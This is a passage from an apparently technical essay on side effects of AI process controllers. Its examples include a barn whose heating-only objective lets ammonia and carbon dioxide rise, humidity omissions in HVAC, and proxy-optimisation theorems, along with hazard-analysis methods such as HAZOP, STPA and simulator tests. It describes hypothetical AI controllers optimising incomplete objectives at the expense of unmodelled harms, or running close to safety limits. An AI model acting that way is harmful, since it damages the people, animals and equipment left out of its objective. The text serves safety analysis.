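He objects to central control mainly on practical grounds. A central controller has no fixed links between measurements and actuators, so it depends entirely on a detailed and costly dynamic model of the whole plant. Tuning is also difficult and indirect, and the controller tends to be slow. Jäschke and colleagues likewise reported in 2017 that few plants used economic MPC, because the model has to be accurate both over seconds and over the long periods that determine profit.

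In his workshop slides, Skogestad is equally sceptical of machine learning, partly because plant records contain too few large changes to learn from. A controller that learns from plant data also can't be built until the plant has been running. Training on a simulator avoids both problems but still requires someone to build a model. The chiller trials by Luo and colleagues are a partial counterexample, since their agent learned by exploring on real equipment.

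Skogestad takes a side in this dispute, and he says he feels rather alone in it among academics. Until about ten years ago he too regarded selectors as old-fashioned. His evidence is long industrial experience and simulations such as the barn, which do not include MPC for comparison. He also reports that plant staff switch off good selector schemes because they do not understand them. He blames poor training, but the staff's difficulty also supports the complaint that such schemes are hard to follow. He concludes that engineers need both approaches, with MPC for complicated cases in large plants that have the resources for it.

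Side effects are easier to trace with simple loops than with a central optimiser, because each loop links a known sensor to a known actuator, even if the loops disturb each other. A central optimiser can move any actuator to improve any term in its objective function. But if that function includes ammonia, the optimiser can use all the actuators together to balance ammonia against warmth and carbon dioxide.

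### What the loss leaves out

Engineers judge any design by a loss that includes only what is in the cost function and the constraints. For Skogestad's propylene column, the best boilup is 15.7 times the feed at his normal energy price and 11.6 times the feed at five times that price. Suppose two identical columns each run at the best boilup for their owner's prices. One owner pays only for fuel, while the other also pays an emissions charge that makes energy five times as expensive. The first column boils up 35 per cent more vapour, and the extra fuel causes extra emissions. Both columns have a loss of zero, because each owner compares the actual cost with the lowest cost at that owner's prices.

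Skogestad notes that the cost function could measure environmental impact instead of money, with the economics as a constraint. But somebody has to choose what it measures, and calculating the loss will not reveal an effect that was left out. In the barn at −40 °C, the selectors follow their priorities exactly, but ammonia, which is not among them, rises to almost five times its normal level. To include a limit on ammonia, the farmer would have to decide whether the controller should give up that limit before or after the cows begin to freeze.

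## How an incomplete objective hides consequences

Suppose the farmer puts off that decision and installs an AI controller whose objective has no term for ammonia. Whether ammonia stays low then depends on what else the objective leaves out and which actuators the controller can move.

### Saving heat in the barn

On a night at −5 °C, the heater in the illustrative barn has to supply whatever heat the cows do not:

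$$h = (Cq + W)(T - T_{\text{out}}) - H$$

The table gives the heater power $h$ needed to keep the barn at 5 °C, using the same invented figures as before.

| Airflow (m³/h) | Heater (kW) | Carbon dioxide (ppm) | Ammonia (mg/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 36.7 | 920 | 3.0 |
| 17,200 | 27.5 | 1000 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 1420 | 6.0 |
| 9,000 | 0 | 1530 | 6.7 |

If the objective is heating cost alone, halving the airflow from 20,000 m³/h scores very well, because it cuts the heater's power by 91 per cent. The extra carbon dioxide and ammonia do not affect the score.

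The result gets worse if any temperature between 5 and 20 °C is acceptable. Heating then costs nothing at any airflow from 1,800 to 9,000 m³/h, so all these airflows are equally good under the objective. If the designer adds the small cost of the fan's electricity, 1,800 m³/h becomes the cheapest choice. At that airflow, the cows' heat warms the barn to 20 °C, but carbon dioxide reaches about 6,000 ppm, twice the level at which Skogestad's cows fall ill, and ammonia reaches 33 mg/m³.

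Restoring the 1000 ppm limit brings the airflow back to 17,200 m³/h. This also returns ammonia to 3.5 mg/m³ even though it still has no limit of its own, which is an example of partial control.

Suppose the machine that scrapes manure off the floor breaks down, and the floor releases twice as much ammonia. The cows breathe as before, so carbon dioxide stays at 1000 ppm, the temperature at 5 °C and the heater at 27.5 kW. Ammonia doubles to 7 mg/m³, but the controller's score remains perfect. Strictly, this rise is not a side effect, because the controller did not cause it, but the controller could have prevented it. An airflow of 34,500 m³/h would bring ammonia back to 3.5 mg/m³. This would require 85 kW of heat, and nothing in the objective or the measurements would make the controller increase the airflow.

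### Forms of omission

A consequence can escape the objective in several ways, and each needs a different repair.

| Form of omission | Example in the barn | What including it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured | Ammonia | A sensor or an estimate, then a term or limit |
| Measured, but in no objective or limit | Humidity, if the barn has a meter | A term or limit |
| Wrong weight or limit | Carbon dioxide with too small a penalty | A better estimate of the harm |
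| Beyond the time horizon | Damp that rots the roof over several winters | A longer horizon, or a limit on an early sign of damage |
| Outside the plant boundary | Emissions from the power station that supplies the heater | A charge or limit on the electricity used |

Saisubramanian and colleagues illustrate the difference between the first two forms with a robot that scratches a wall. The robot may observe the scratch but have no information that scratches are undesirable, so it may not try to avoid them.

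Giving a variable the wrong weight can have a similar effect to omitting it. Suppose the barn's reward subtracts the heating cost and a penalty for each ppm of carbon dioxide above 1,000. Near that limit, reducing the airflow by 1,000 m³/h saves 3.3 kW of heat and adds about 35 ppm. The limit therefore holds if the penalty per ppm is at least the price of 0.1 kW of heat. With half that penalty, the airflow with the highest reward is about 12,200 m³/h, which puts carbon dioxide at 1,240 ppm and ammonia at 4.9 mg/m³. This mistake matters in practice because, according to *A Unified Python Framework for Direct PPO-based Control of AHUs* (2026), most RL studies of heating and ventilation treat indoor air quality as a penalty and not as a primary objective.

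Better design can remove some omissions, but probably not all. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract. People leave gaps in contracts because covering everything is impossible or too expensive, and because some terms are too costly to enforce. Reward designers face similar limits. For example, a farmer may want healthy cows, but no sensor measures health, so the designer gives the controller limits on gas and temperature instead.

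### Why side effects tend to be harmful

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known general account. In its example, a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The robot will probably knock over the vase. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but it may not be feasible to list everything in the room that the robot could damage. An objective that covers one aspect of the environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest. The agent may therefore cause major disruption for a tiny advantage, just as saving a little fan electricity made 6,000 ppm of carbon dioxide the best choice in the barn.

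Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average, because they disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences. This argument applies fairly well to an industrial plant. Operators settle on their usual conditions over years, and those conditions may protect equipment or neighbours in ways that nobody wrote down. But some of a plant's usual practices may be harmful, and an AI controller that ends one of them has a welcome side effect.

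Saisubramanian and colleagues classify negative side effects by seven properties: how severe they are, whether they are reversible, whether the agent can avoid them, how often they occur, whether chance plays a part, whether the agent can observe them and whether they prevent it from completing its task. In the barn, the extra ammonia on a cold night is predictable and avoidable, though the ventilation needed to avoid it would let heat out. More ventilation would clear the ammonia within an hour or two, but any harm to the cows' lungs might last longer. The controller cannot observe the ammonia, which does not interfere with heating the barn. This makes the side effect harder to discover, because designers notice side effects that stop the task but have trouble identifying others in advance.

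Even a controller with a complete objective can cause side effects if its model of the world is incomplete or wrong. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls in the road. Avoiding obstacles was a good objective, but the cars lacked the information that edging forward would scare the birds away. Similarly, a barn controller with an ammonia limit could still exceed that limit if its model of the floor were wrong.

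### A theorem about missing terms

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when optimising an incomplete objective must lead to a bad outcome. They describe the world by $L$ attributes, $s_1$ to $s_L$, which in the barn could be warmth, fresh air, freedom from ammonia and money saved. People want more of each attribute, so the true utility of a state, $U(s)$, rises with every one. Resources are limited, so only states with cost $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, and $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute $s_i$ cannot fall below a minimum $b_i$. The AI system maximises a proxy, an objective that depends on only some of the attributes.

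The first result is that if the optimisation settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value there. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, so the optimisation could not have finished.

A state with some attributes at their minimum is not necessarily terrible, so the second theorem adds a condition. For any level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good must form a compact set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse. If this condition holds, and at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough, then optimising the proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove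 the converse, that the guarantee requires compactness.

The researchers illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can be negative, those two end at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a utility of 14.1. In the researchers' calculations, utility first rises and then falls below its starting value, and it ends below that value whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

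### When the theorem does not apply

Because cost rises with every attribute, any attribute in the model can get worse while all the others stay the same. This does not hold for the barn's fan. As long as ammonia rises and falls with carbon dioxide, the controller cannot trade one for the other. Building engineers use the same kind of link. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) uses carbon dioxide from occupants to indicate whether ventilation is adequate. This indicator is less reliable for vapours from fresh paint, which do not depend on how many people are present.

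An extra actuator can remove this protection. Suppose the farmer also lets the AI decide how often to run the manure scraper, whose motor uses electricity. Leaving the scraper off saves money and has no effect on carbon dioxide or temperature, so the controller would never run it, and ammonia would rise as far as the floor allowed. The controller can now make the theorem's trade, although the objective and limits have not changed.

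In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because a lower limit on the missing attribute can prevent the loss. In his example, utility is $x + y$, neither attribute can be negative and $2^x + 2^y$ cannot exceed 20. Maximising $x$ alone ends with $x$ at about 4.25 and $y$ at zero, for a utility of about 4.25. That is a loss for a world that started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but a slight gain for one that started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4. The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lowest value, even though an incomplete objective can plainly do damage when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

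Neth proposes a simpler test, which he calls Actual Balance. It requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is now above its minimum, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. If both conditions hold, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. A farmer could apply this test by asking whether any saving on heat would make up for the worst air the fan can produce. Neth adds that all these results concern the long run and do not show how soon the harm appears. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), reviewers also questioned how well the original theorem applied to real settings.

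Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify two possible remedies. The first is for the system to hold every missing attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard when the attributes are numerous and unknown, and impact penalties are an attempt to approximate it. The second is for people to revise the proxy as conditions change. In the worst case this also fails, because the system could ruin a missing attribute for almost no gain before anyone reacts. If the system sacrifices missing attributes only when doing so serves the proxy, frequent revision can guarantee improvement, provided the system changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. Neth objects that the designers would have to measure every attribute, and they usually chose a proxy because that is difficult. He more modestly suggests that they stop optimising when things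 seem to be getting worse overall.

### A crude unit at its limits

Sometimes the objective omits the safety margin. In the essay *Process Safety, Gorillas and AI*, Ian Sutton imagines an AI controller that maximises the throughput of a crude unit, the part of a refinery that heats crude oil in a furnace and separates it in a distillation column. The designers correctly set limits on the furnace temperature and on flooding, in which liquid backs up inside the column. The controller learns that running very close to these limits raises production by 1 to 2 per cent. It stays within the limits, but a drifting instrument, a sticky valve or a sudden drop in reflux is now more likely to push the unit out of control.

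Sutton gives no plant data, and his example resembles ordinary good practice. He notes that many advanced controllers already tend in this direction. Skogestad recommends setting a plant's throughput at its bottleneck so that the controller can hold that limit tightly, with minimum back-off. If the controller runs too close to the limit, engineers can lower the limit to increase the back-off, or add the expected cost of exceeding the limit to the objective.

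Suppose the furnace temperature is normally distributed around its set point, with a standard deviation of 5 °C. Each degree of back-off costs $1,000 a day in lost production. All the figures are invented.

| Back-off (°C) | Time above limit | Total daily cost if time above the limit costs $100,000 a day | Total daily cost if it costs $1 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $50,000 | $500,000 |
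| 5 | 16% | $20,900 | $163,700 |
| 10 | 2.3% | $12,300 | $32,800 |
| 15 | 0.13% | $15,100 | $16,300 |

The best back-off is about 10 °C at the lower damage cost and about 15 °C at the higher one. Someone still has to estimate the damage, but once the objective includes that estimate, it accounts for the margin.

By the same calculation, if Sutton's AI controller halves the temperature swings, a back-off of 5 °C keeps the furnace below its limit as reliably as 10 °C did before. Some of the extra production may therefore come from better control rather than added risk.

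However, the table shows routine swings, while Sutton is worried about upsets. If a failure makes the temperature rise by 2 °C a minute, a 10 °C margin gives the operators five minutes and a 5 °C margin gives them two and a half, however steady the furnace was beforehand. A year of training records may also contain no example of a failure that happens once in ten years, in which case a penalty for its consequences would not have affected the controller's training. For rare upsets, an imposed back-off is the safer choice. Its size should account for ordinary variation, how quickly conditions can deteriorate and how long people need to respond.

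### Evidence from buildings

Humidity is the clearest worked example. Raman, Devaprasad and colleagues (2019), in *MPC for Energy Efficient HVAC Control with Humidity and Latent Heat Considerations*, simulated the air conditioning of a 465 m² university auditorium in Florida. They compared an MPC system that included humidity, another that did not, and a conventional rule-based controller. They simulated each for 24 hours on a hot and humid day, a mild day and a cold day. None of the three was an AI controller in the sense used here, but omitting humidity would affect a learned controller in the same way.

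All three controllers kept the temperature almost entirely within its limits. On the hot day and the mild day, however, the MPC system that did not account for humidity let the air become far too damp after the audience had left. It used slightly cooler outdoor air for free cooling, but that air was humid, and the equipment had to use energy to condense the extra moisture. The system used about 5 per cent more energy than the one that included humidity, although it was meant to reduce energy use.

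While the auditorium was full, the same system kept humidity within limits by luck. The audience gave off so much heat that the system chilled the supply air to 12.8 °C, which also dried it. Raman and colleagues call this an "unintended, but good, side effect". On the cold day the outdoor air was dry, so the omission did no harm. A trial held only in winter or only during lectures would therefore have missed the problem. The researchers warn that damp nights over a whole season could cause mould, and that experiments shorter than a few months may be inadequate.

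The published results of three earlier trials of MPC in real buildings, in Switzerland, Prague and Illinois, did not include indoor humidity. This omission hardly matters for Prague, where the trial took place in winter, but part of the Swiss trial took place in hot and humid weather. Nobody can tell from the published results whether the controllers kept the air dry enough.

Leaving a variable out of a controller's model can also make it harder to keep to a limit that is in the controller's instructions. In *Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for Residential Air Conditioning* (2024), a field study of home air conditioning, MPC systems with and without a model of humidity used almost the same energy, 2.34 and 2.32 kWh per degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, compared with 3.14 without MPC. When the task was to stay below a power limit, however, modelling humidity cut the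 time above the limit by 80 per cent, to 11 minutes a day, which implies about 55 minutes a day for the MPC system without it.

Specifications for building controls cover many variables. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) lists temperature, pressure, carbon dioxide, humidity, carbon monoxide, flow, air velocity and the pressure drop across filters. Learned controllers may measure far fewer. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), RL saved 20.9 per cent of a home heat pump's energy and MPC saved 18.1 per cent, though the margins of error were wide (2.6 to 38.3 per cent for RL). Both controllers adjusted the thermostat using measurements of indoor temperature and electric power. The savings may well have been harmless, but a controller with those two inputs cannot respond if the air becomes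 damp or stale.

### Evidence from coal-fired boilers

Reducing the excess air in a boiler involves a similar conflict. Less heat escapes up the chimney and usually less nitrogen oxide forms, but too little air leaves carbon monoxide in the flue gas and can speed up corrosion of the boiler tubes.

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes an RL system that advises operators at four coal-fired power plants in China. The researchers used data from more than 800 sensors, but the reward has only two terms, combustion efficiency (weighted 0.8) and nitrogen oxide reduction (weighted 0.2). Separate penalties cover safety constraints such as load, internal pressure and temperature. With these weights, one extra unit of efficiency can offset up to four units of worse emissions, each measured on the scale the designers chose for it.

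At the Nanning plant, operators followed the system's advice in tests of 1 to 1.5 hours at three power levels. Efficiency rose by at most 0.31 to 0.52 per cent from the start of each test. Nitrogen oxides stayed fairly stable, although the instruments measured them before the unit that removes them from the flue gas. Oxygen in the flue gas, carbon in the ash and exhaust temperature all fell, which Zhan and colleagues take as signs of better combustion. The lower carbon content supports this interpretation, because it suggests that more of the coal burned. But one would also expect oxygen to fall before carbon monoxide begins to rise, so a direct carbon monoxide measurement would be more convincing.

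None of these field trials documents a learned controller that met its target while worsening a variable outside its objective. That is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because a trial that records mainly the target variables would seldom reveal one. Slow damage is even easier to miss. If a controller steadies a temperature by moving a valve every five seconds, an hour-long test would show the steadier temperature, but the valve wear might not show up until an inspection years later.

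## Finding side effects before the controller goes live

Before engineers connect an AI controller, they need a list of every variable its outputs could change. They cannot take this list from the controller's objective, because the objective may omit some of those variables.

### A table of outputs and effects

One simple method is to make a table with a column for every AI output and a row for every variable it might affect, including variables that have no sensor. Each cell gives the sign, size and delay of the effect. Two more columns give the variable's limit, if it has one, and who or what would detect a harmful change.

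The example below uses the illustrative barn with an airflow of 20,000 m³/h and an outdoor temperature of −5 °C. The AI controls the fan, the heater and the manure scraper. The figures are invented, and the delays in minutes are time constants for the air alone.

| Variable | Fan: 1,000 m³/h more air | Heater: 1 kW more | Scraper: one more run a day | Limit | Who or what would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
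| Carbon dioxide | −25 ppm, 9 min | None | None | 1000 ppm | Sensor |
| Temperature | −0.23 °C, 8 min | +0.13 °C, 8 min | None | 5 to 20 °C | Sensor |
| Ammonia in the barn | −0.15 mg/m³, 9 min | Probably a slight rise, hours | Fall, hours | None | Farmer, by smell |
| Relative humidity | Sign uncertain | Fall, minutes | Probably a slight fall | None | Nobody, until the walls are wet |
| Draught and noise | Rise, seconds | None | Brief noise | None | Farmer, if present |
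| Ammonia reaching neighbours | A burst, perhaps a lasting rise | Probably a slight rise, hours | Uncertain | None | Neighbours |

The gain matrix had a zero for the heater's effect on ammonia because it was calculated from a balance with a constant release from the floor. A warmer floor probably releases more. For relative humidity, even the sign of the fan's effect is unclear, because extra air carries moisture out but also cools the barn, and cold air can hold less moisture. Writing "uncertain" in a cell is better than leaving it blank, because engineers can then see what they need to measure.

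Some rows come from the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows its equipment, pipes, sensors and control loops. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes an AI system for running a simulated chemical plant, uses a diagram with eight control loops and eleven interlocks. This kind of diagram would not show ammonia rising from a wet floor, so for that row the engineer has to ask the people who clean the barn, treat the cows or live next door.

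If the AI sends set points, each column should describe a set point, and the cells should include the responses of the lower loops. Some cells then need two entries. Extra heat from the gas heater, for example, lowers carbon dioxide when the fan can speed up but raises it when the fan stays at its minimum speed.

Ammonia and humidity need attention first because they have no limit and people might not notice a change in them for a whole night. The AI also has no reason to run the scraper, because all the benefits in the scraper column are in rows without a limit.

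### HAZOP

The table describes small changes in a plant that works normally. A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, also covers large changes and faults. Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the method in the 1960s, according to Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, a review of its strengths and weaknesses. A team of specialists works through the plant in six steps:

1. Choose a node, which is a section of the plant with one function, such as the barn's ventilation.
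2. Choose a guide word from a standard list, such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse".
3. Combine it with a quantity to form a deviation, such as "less flow".
4. List the possible causes of the deviation.
5. Work out the consequences of each cause.
6. Identify the existing safeguards and decide whether they are enough.

The guide words also suit control systems. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) notes that they can express deviations in sensor readings, control signals and actuator responses. In the barn, suppose the ventilation should deliver 17,200 m³/h, the airflow that holds carbon dioxide at 1000 ppm when all the cows are inside. The team might record three causes of "less flow":

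| Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slipping belt limits the fan to 10,000 m³/h | Carbon dioxide 1420 ppm, ammonia 6 mg/m³ | Carbon dioxide alarm | A fan speed sensor |
| The carbon dioxide sensor reads 300 ppm too low, so the AI slows the fan to 11,400 m³/h | Carbon dioxide 1300 ppm, ammonia 5.3 mg/m³ | None, because the alarm uses the same sensor | A second sensor |
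| Half the cows leave, so the AI slows the fan to 8,600 m³/h | Carbon dioxide 1000 ppm, ammonia 7 mg/m³ | None | An ammonia sensor |

The team could easily miss the third cause. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* that HAZOP assumes a problem arises only when something deviates from the design's intention. An airflow of 8,600 m³/h in a half-empty barn is a deviation if the team wrote that the fan should "give the cows healthy air", but not if they wrote that it should "keep carbon dioxide below 1000 ppm". The wording matters especially for an AI controller with an incomplete objective, because its harmful actions may not involve a fault. The team should also consider the controller as a possible cause of every deviation, even when all the equipment works.

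HAZOP takes a lot of time. Pasman and Rogers recommend limiting sessions to half a day because the work is tiring. They warn that even a careful study may miss important scenarios. Because the team examines one node at a time, it can also overlook hazards that arise between nodes. Operators often have no access to the results.

### STPA

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from commands instead of physical quantities. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it from the idea that accidents result from inadequate control and can happen even when every component works. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the plant states that could lead to them. They then draw the controllers with their commands and feedback, identify unsafe commands and look for their causes. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* define an accident as anything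 unacceptable that must be prevented, which includes damage to the cows' lungs.

The slides use the example of a reactor in which a catalyst starts a heat-producing reaction and water cools the reactor. Opening the catalyst valve is a normal command, but it is dangerous while the water valve is closed. An analyst therefore records the context along with the controller and the command. STPA distinguishes four kinds of unsafe control action, and the following table shows each kind for a command to reduce the barn's airflow.

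| Kind of unsafe control action | Example in the barn |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires | The AI does not slow the fan when the heater is at full power and the barn is about to freeze |
| The controller gives an unsafe command | The AI slows the fan while the floor is wet and half the cows are outside |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The AI slows the fan before the scraper has finished stirring up the manure |
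| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The AI keeps the fan slow all night after a short cold spell |

The analyst turns each unsafe action into a constraint. The second row gives the rule that the controller must not slow the fan while the floor is releasing a lot of ammonia. The AI cannot follow this rule because it has no information about the floor. In the last step, the analyst searches the control loop for such causes, including missing feedback, a wrong model of the process and conflicting commands from another controller. In this example, the analyst finds that the loop has no ammonia sensor.

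On a freezing night with a wet floor, the first two rows conflict, just as the frost and ammonia interlocks would. The farmer then has to choose between the two harms or install a larger heater.

HAZOP and STPA overlap. A slipping belt, for example, can appear in HAZOP as a cause of "less flow" and in STPA as an actuator that does not carry out a command. HAZOP suits physical faults that change a flow or temperature, such as blocked ducts and leaks, while STPA draws more attention to timing and context. Teikari, who compared four methods for the Finnish research centre VTT, reports that in some systems STPA found faults that the traditional methods had missed. Pasman and Rogers also see promise in STPA but warn that analysts who start with the lowest loops and work upwards easily get lost in detail.

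Both methods depend on someone thinking of ammonia, either as a consequence of low airflow or as part of a loss. A table of outputs and effects helps because the team can check each row against its HAZOP worksheet or its list of losses. Even with all three, the team may still miss some effects. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) write in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that they know of no hazard analysis that is guaranteed to be complete.

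### Adaptations to learned controllers

A conventional HAZOP examines the plant but not the data used to train a learned controller. Qi, Conmy and colleagues add two levels to the analysis, one for the development of the machine-learning model and one for its internal structure. They also adapt the guide words, so that "less" can mean too little data, and add new ones, including "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed". In their example, an underwater vehicle uses a camera to find its dock. The deviation "wrong label" in the training images leads to poor recognition, which can send the vehicle off course.

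In the barn example, the team would respond to "less data" by checking which conditions are rare in the training records. They might find very few records of cold nights with a half-empty barn. The researchers leave open how best to connect findings at different levels, and the probabilities in their example are only illustrative.

Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) extend STPA in a similar way in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Their version, DeepSTPA, adds the data and training process to the control diagram. They try it on an automatic emergency braking system. Neither case study involves a chemical plant or a building.

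### Searching with a simulator

A simulator lets engineers try commands that would be too dangerous or expensive in a real plant. They can begin by changing one AI output at a time and recording every variable until the simulated plant settles. This fills in many cells of the table and catches slow effects. They can then try combinations of outputs under different disturbances.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of outputs. Twelve outputs, as many as the chiller agent had, give 531,441 combinations at only three levels each, without varying the weather. Testing every pair of outputs at three levels, with the others at their normal values, takes at most 594 runs. That would catch most interactions between two outputs but not those that require three.

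These sweeps show what the equipment can do, regardless of the controller. To see what the trained AI does, engineers also need to connect it to the simulator and vary the disturbances. Suppose the barn's AI always holds carbon dioxide at 1000 ppm and the temperature at 5 °C. As in the earlier examples, ammonia then doubles from 3.5 to 7 mg/m³ if half the cows leave or if the floor releases twice as much. Testing both disturbances together would show that ammonia can reach 14 mg/m³. The controller keeps to its limits equally well with neither disturbance, either one, or both, so a search that recorded only the reward would miss the problem.

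A controller can complete its task in every test and still break a safety limit. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to reinforcement learning and tested a simulated delivery drone. They divided its mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, then varied the wind and the obstacles. In still air, the drone got past a single tree in all 20 test flights, but the recorded flight paths showed that it had come closer to the tree than the permitted 0.25 metres.

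The success rate fell to 95 per cent in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, to 55 per cent at 9 and to 40 per cent at 18. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to use in winds up to 4.5 metres per second with obstacles like those in training. That conclusion seems too generous, because the drone broke the distance limit even without wind. The sample is also small. Even if all 20 flights succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

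### HAZOP on a process simulator

*Development of a Software Tool for Hazard Identification Based on Process Simulation* (Janošovský, Danko and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that automates part of a HAZOP using the commercial simulator Aspen HYSYS. The program turns guide words into numerical changes, such as a feed temperature 25 per cent below its design value, and the simulator calculates the resulting steady state. The program then looks for dangerous values, unusually sensitive variables and conditions under which the plant has more than one possible steady state.

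One of their two cases was a plant that makes ammonia from natural gas. When the feed entering the ammonia reactor was at least 25 per cent colder than designed, production fell almost to zero. Returning the feed to its normal temperature did not restore production, and the plant would have needed a new start-up. The researchers discovered this by running the temperature changes in both directions, starting each run where the previous one had ended. If they had reset the plant before every run, they would have seen the collapse but not how hard it was to reverse. A table of gains, which covers only small changes, would not have shown this either.

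The other case was a reactor that makes propylene glycol from propylene oxide and water. Cutting the cooling water by 34 per cent or more took the reactor above 97 °C, where much of the mixture would evaporate. Under some other conditions, the simulator could not find a solution with the reaction running, so it switched the reaction off and calculated temperatures below freezing. Janošovský and colleagues recognised these results as unreal, but an AI controller trained on them and rewarded for keeping the reactor cool might learn to seek out those conditions.

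Neither case separates the effect of a disturbance from that of the controller's response, but an earlier study by the same research group does. In *Use of LOPA Concept to Support Automated Simulation-Based HAZOP Study*, Danko, Janošovský and colleagues (2018) used their own mathematical model of a propylene glycol reactor that normally runs at 86 °C. They changed the flow of propylene oxide by four amounts, first without a controller and then with a PI controller that adjusted the cooling.

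The controller brought the reactor back to 86 °C after increases of 30 and 66 per cent. Without it, the 66 per cent increase had made the temperature oscillate. But the controller made the response worse after an increase of 120 per cent and after a decrease of 17 per cent. The decrease is more worrying because the controller started an oscillation after only a small disturbance. Engineers could test an AI controller in the same way, by comparing runs with and without it, and add a third set of runs with the controller it would replace.

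### Effects missing from the simulator

Simulations of Skogestad's barn model would not show a rise in ammonia, however many were run, because none of the model's equations includes ammonia. Adding the simple ammonia balance would help only to the extent that the floor releases ammonia at a constant rate, as the balance assumes.

Engineers can compare the simulator's variables with the rows of the table. Any row the simulator does not calculate needs another test. For example, before the AI takes over, the farmer could slow the fan for an hour on a mild day and walk through the barn with a portable ammonia meter. Repeating this with a wet floor and with half the cows outside would also test the assumption about the floor.

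### Running the AI without authority to act

Engineers can also connect the AI to the real plant's sensors but leave the existing controller running the plant. A computer records the AI's commands without carrying them out. This shows how the AI responds to real noise, missing readings and unusual weather, and how often its commands differ greatly from the existing controller's.

However, the AI's commands are only recorded, not carried out. Suppose the old controller keeps the barn's airflow at 17,200 m³/h while every five minutes the AI recommends 10,000. The engineer can use the balances to estimate that following this advice would make ammonia settle at 6 mg/m³ instead of 3.5. But carbon dioxide would also rise, and the AI might then speed up the fan again. Because carbon dioxide in the real barn stays at 1000 ppm, the AI never has to respond to the effects its commands would have had.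 The trial therefore cannot reveal an oscillation between the AI and another controller, or slow damage from the way the AI would run the plant.

In a second form of trial, the AI recommends actions and operators decide whether to carry them out. The plant now responds to some of the AI's recommendations, so engineers can measure their effects. But operators may reject the strangest ones, which would go straight to the equipment once the AI acts alone. So if nothing goes wrong during the trial, it may be because the operators rejected harmful recommendations.

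A farmer who rejects the controller's advice may identify a variable that the engineers left out. For example, he might refuse to slow the fan because the barn already smells. Engineers should record each refusal with its reason and add any missing variable to the table. Part of the trial should take place in the barn, because a farmer watching a screen at home wouldn't notice the smell.

### After retraining or a new objective

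Industrial plants use a procedure called management of change to review alterations before making them. Someone describes the change, specialists assess its consequences, and a responsible person approves it. Plants usually exempt like-for-like replacements, such as a new pump with the same specification as the old one.

A retrained AI controller can look like such a replacement because it reads the same sensors and moves the same actuators. But it may act differently in the same conditions, so it should go through the full procedure. MIT OpenCourseWare lists process changes and incorrect modifications among the causes of unsafe commands. Senczyszyn and colleagues repeat their analysis after each round of retraining, though they have not yet published results for a retrained drone.

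How much work to repeat depends on the change:

| Change | Table of effects | HAZOP and STPA | Tests of the AI in the simulator and without authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new data | Keep | Check the new data for gaps | Repeat |
| New objective or limit | Check every row again | Review the intentions and losses | Repeat |
| New output, such as the scraper | Add a column | Add a node and its commands | Repeat |
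| New equipment, such as a larger fan | Measure the gains again | Review the affected nodes | Update the simulator and repeat |

Engineers should take particular care when changing the controller's objective, even if they change only one weight. In the barn, doubling the penalty for cold more than halved the best fan speed. Engineers should also keep the previous version of the controller and test that they can restore it.

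Hazard studies are usually repeated too rarely to keep up with a controller that is often retrained. Pasman and Rogers report a tendency to repeat a HAZOP every five years, by which time a controller retrained monthly would have changed 60 times. Automated simulator tests can run after every retraining, with the study team meeting only when the test results, the objective or the equipment have changed. A controller that keeps learning while it runs the plant never has a finished version to review. Engineers can avoid this by training a separate copy and installing it only after it has passed the tests.

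## Limits and penalties that restrain side effects

Once a hazard study has listed ammonia, the farmer can install a sensor and choose a limit, say 5 mg/m³. Engineers can enforce that limit in the controller's optimisation, during its training, or before its output reaches the fan. For effects the study missed, AI researchers have proposed penalising change in general.

### Hard and soft limits

At every step, a model predictive control (MPC) system solves a problem of the form

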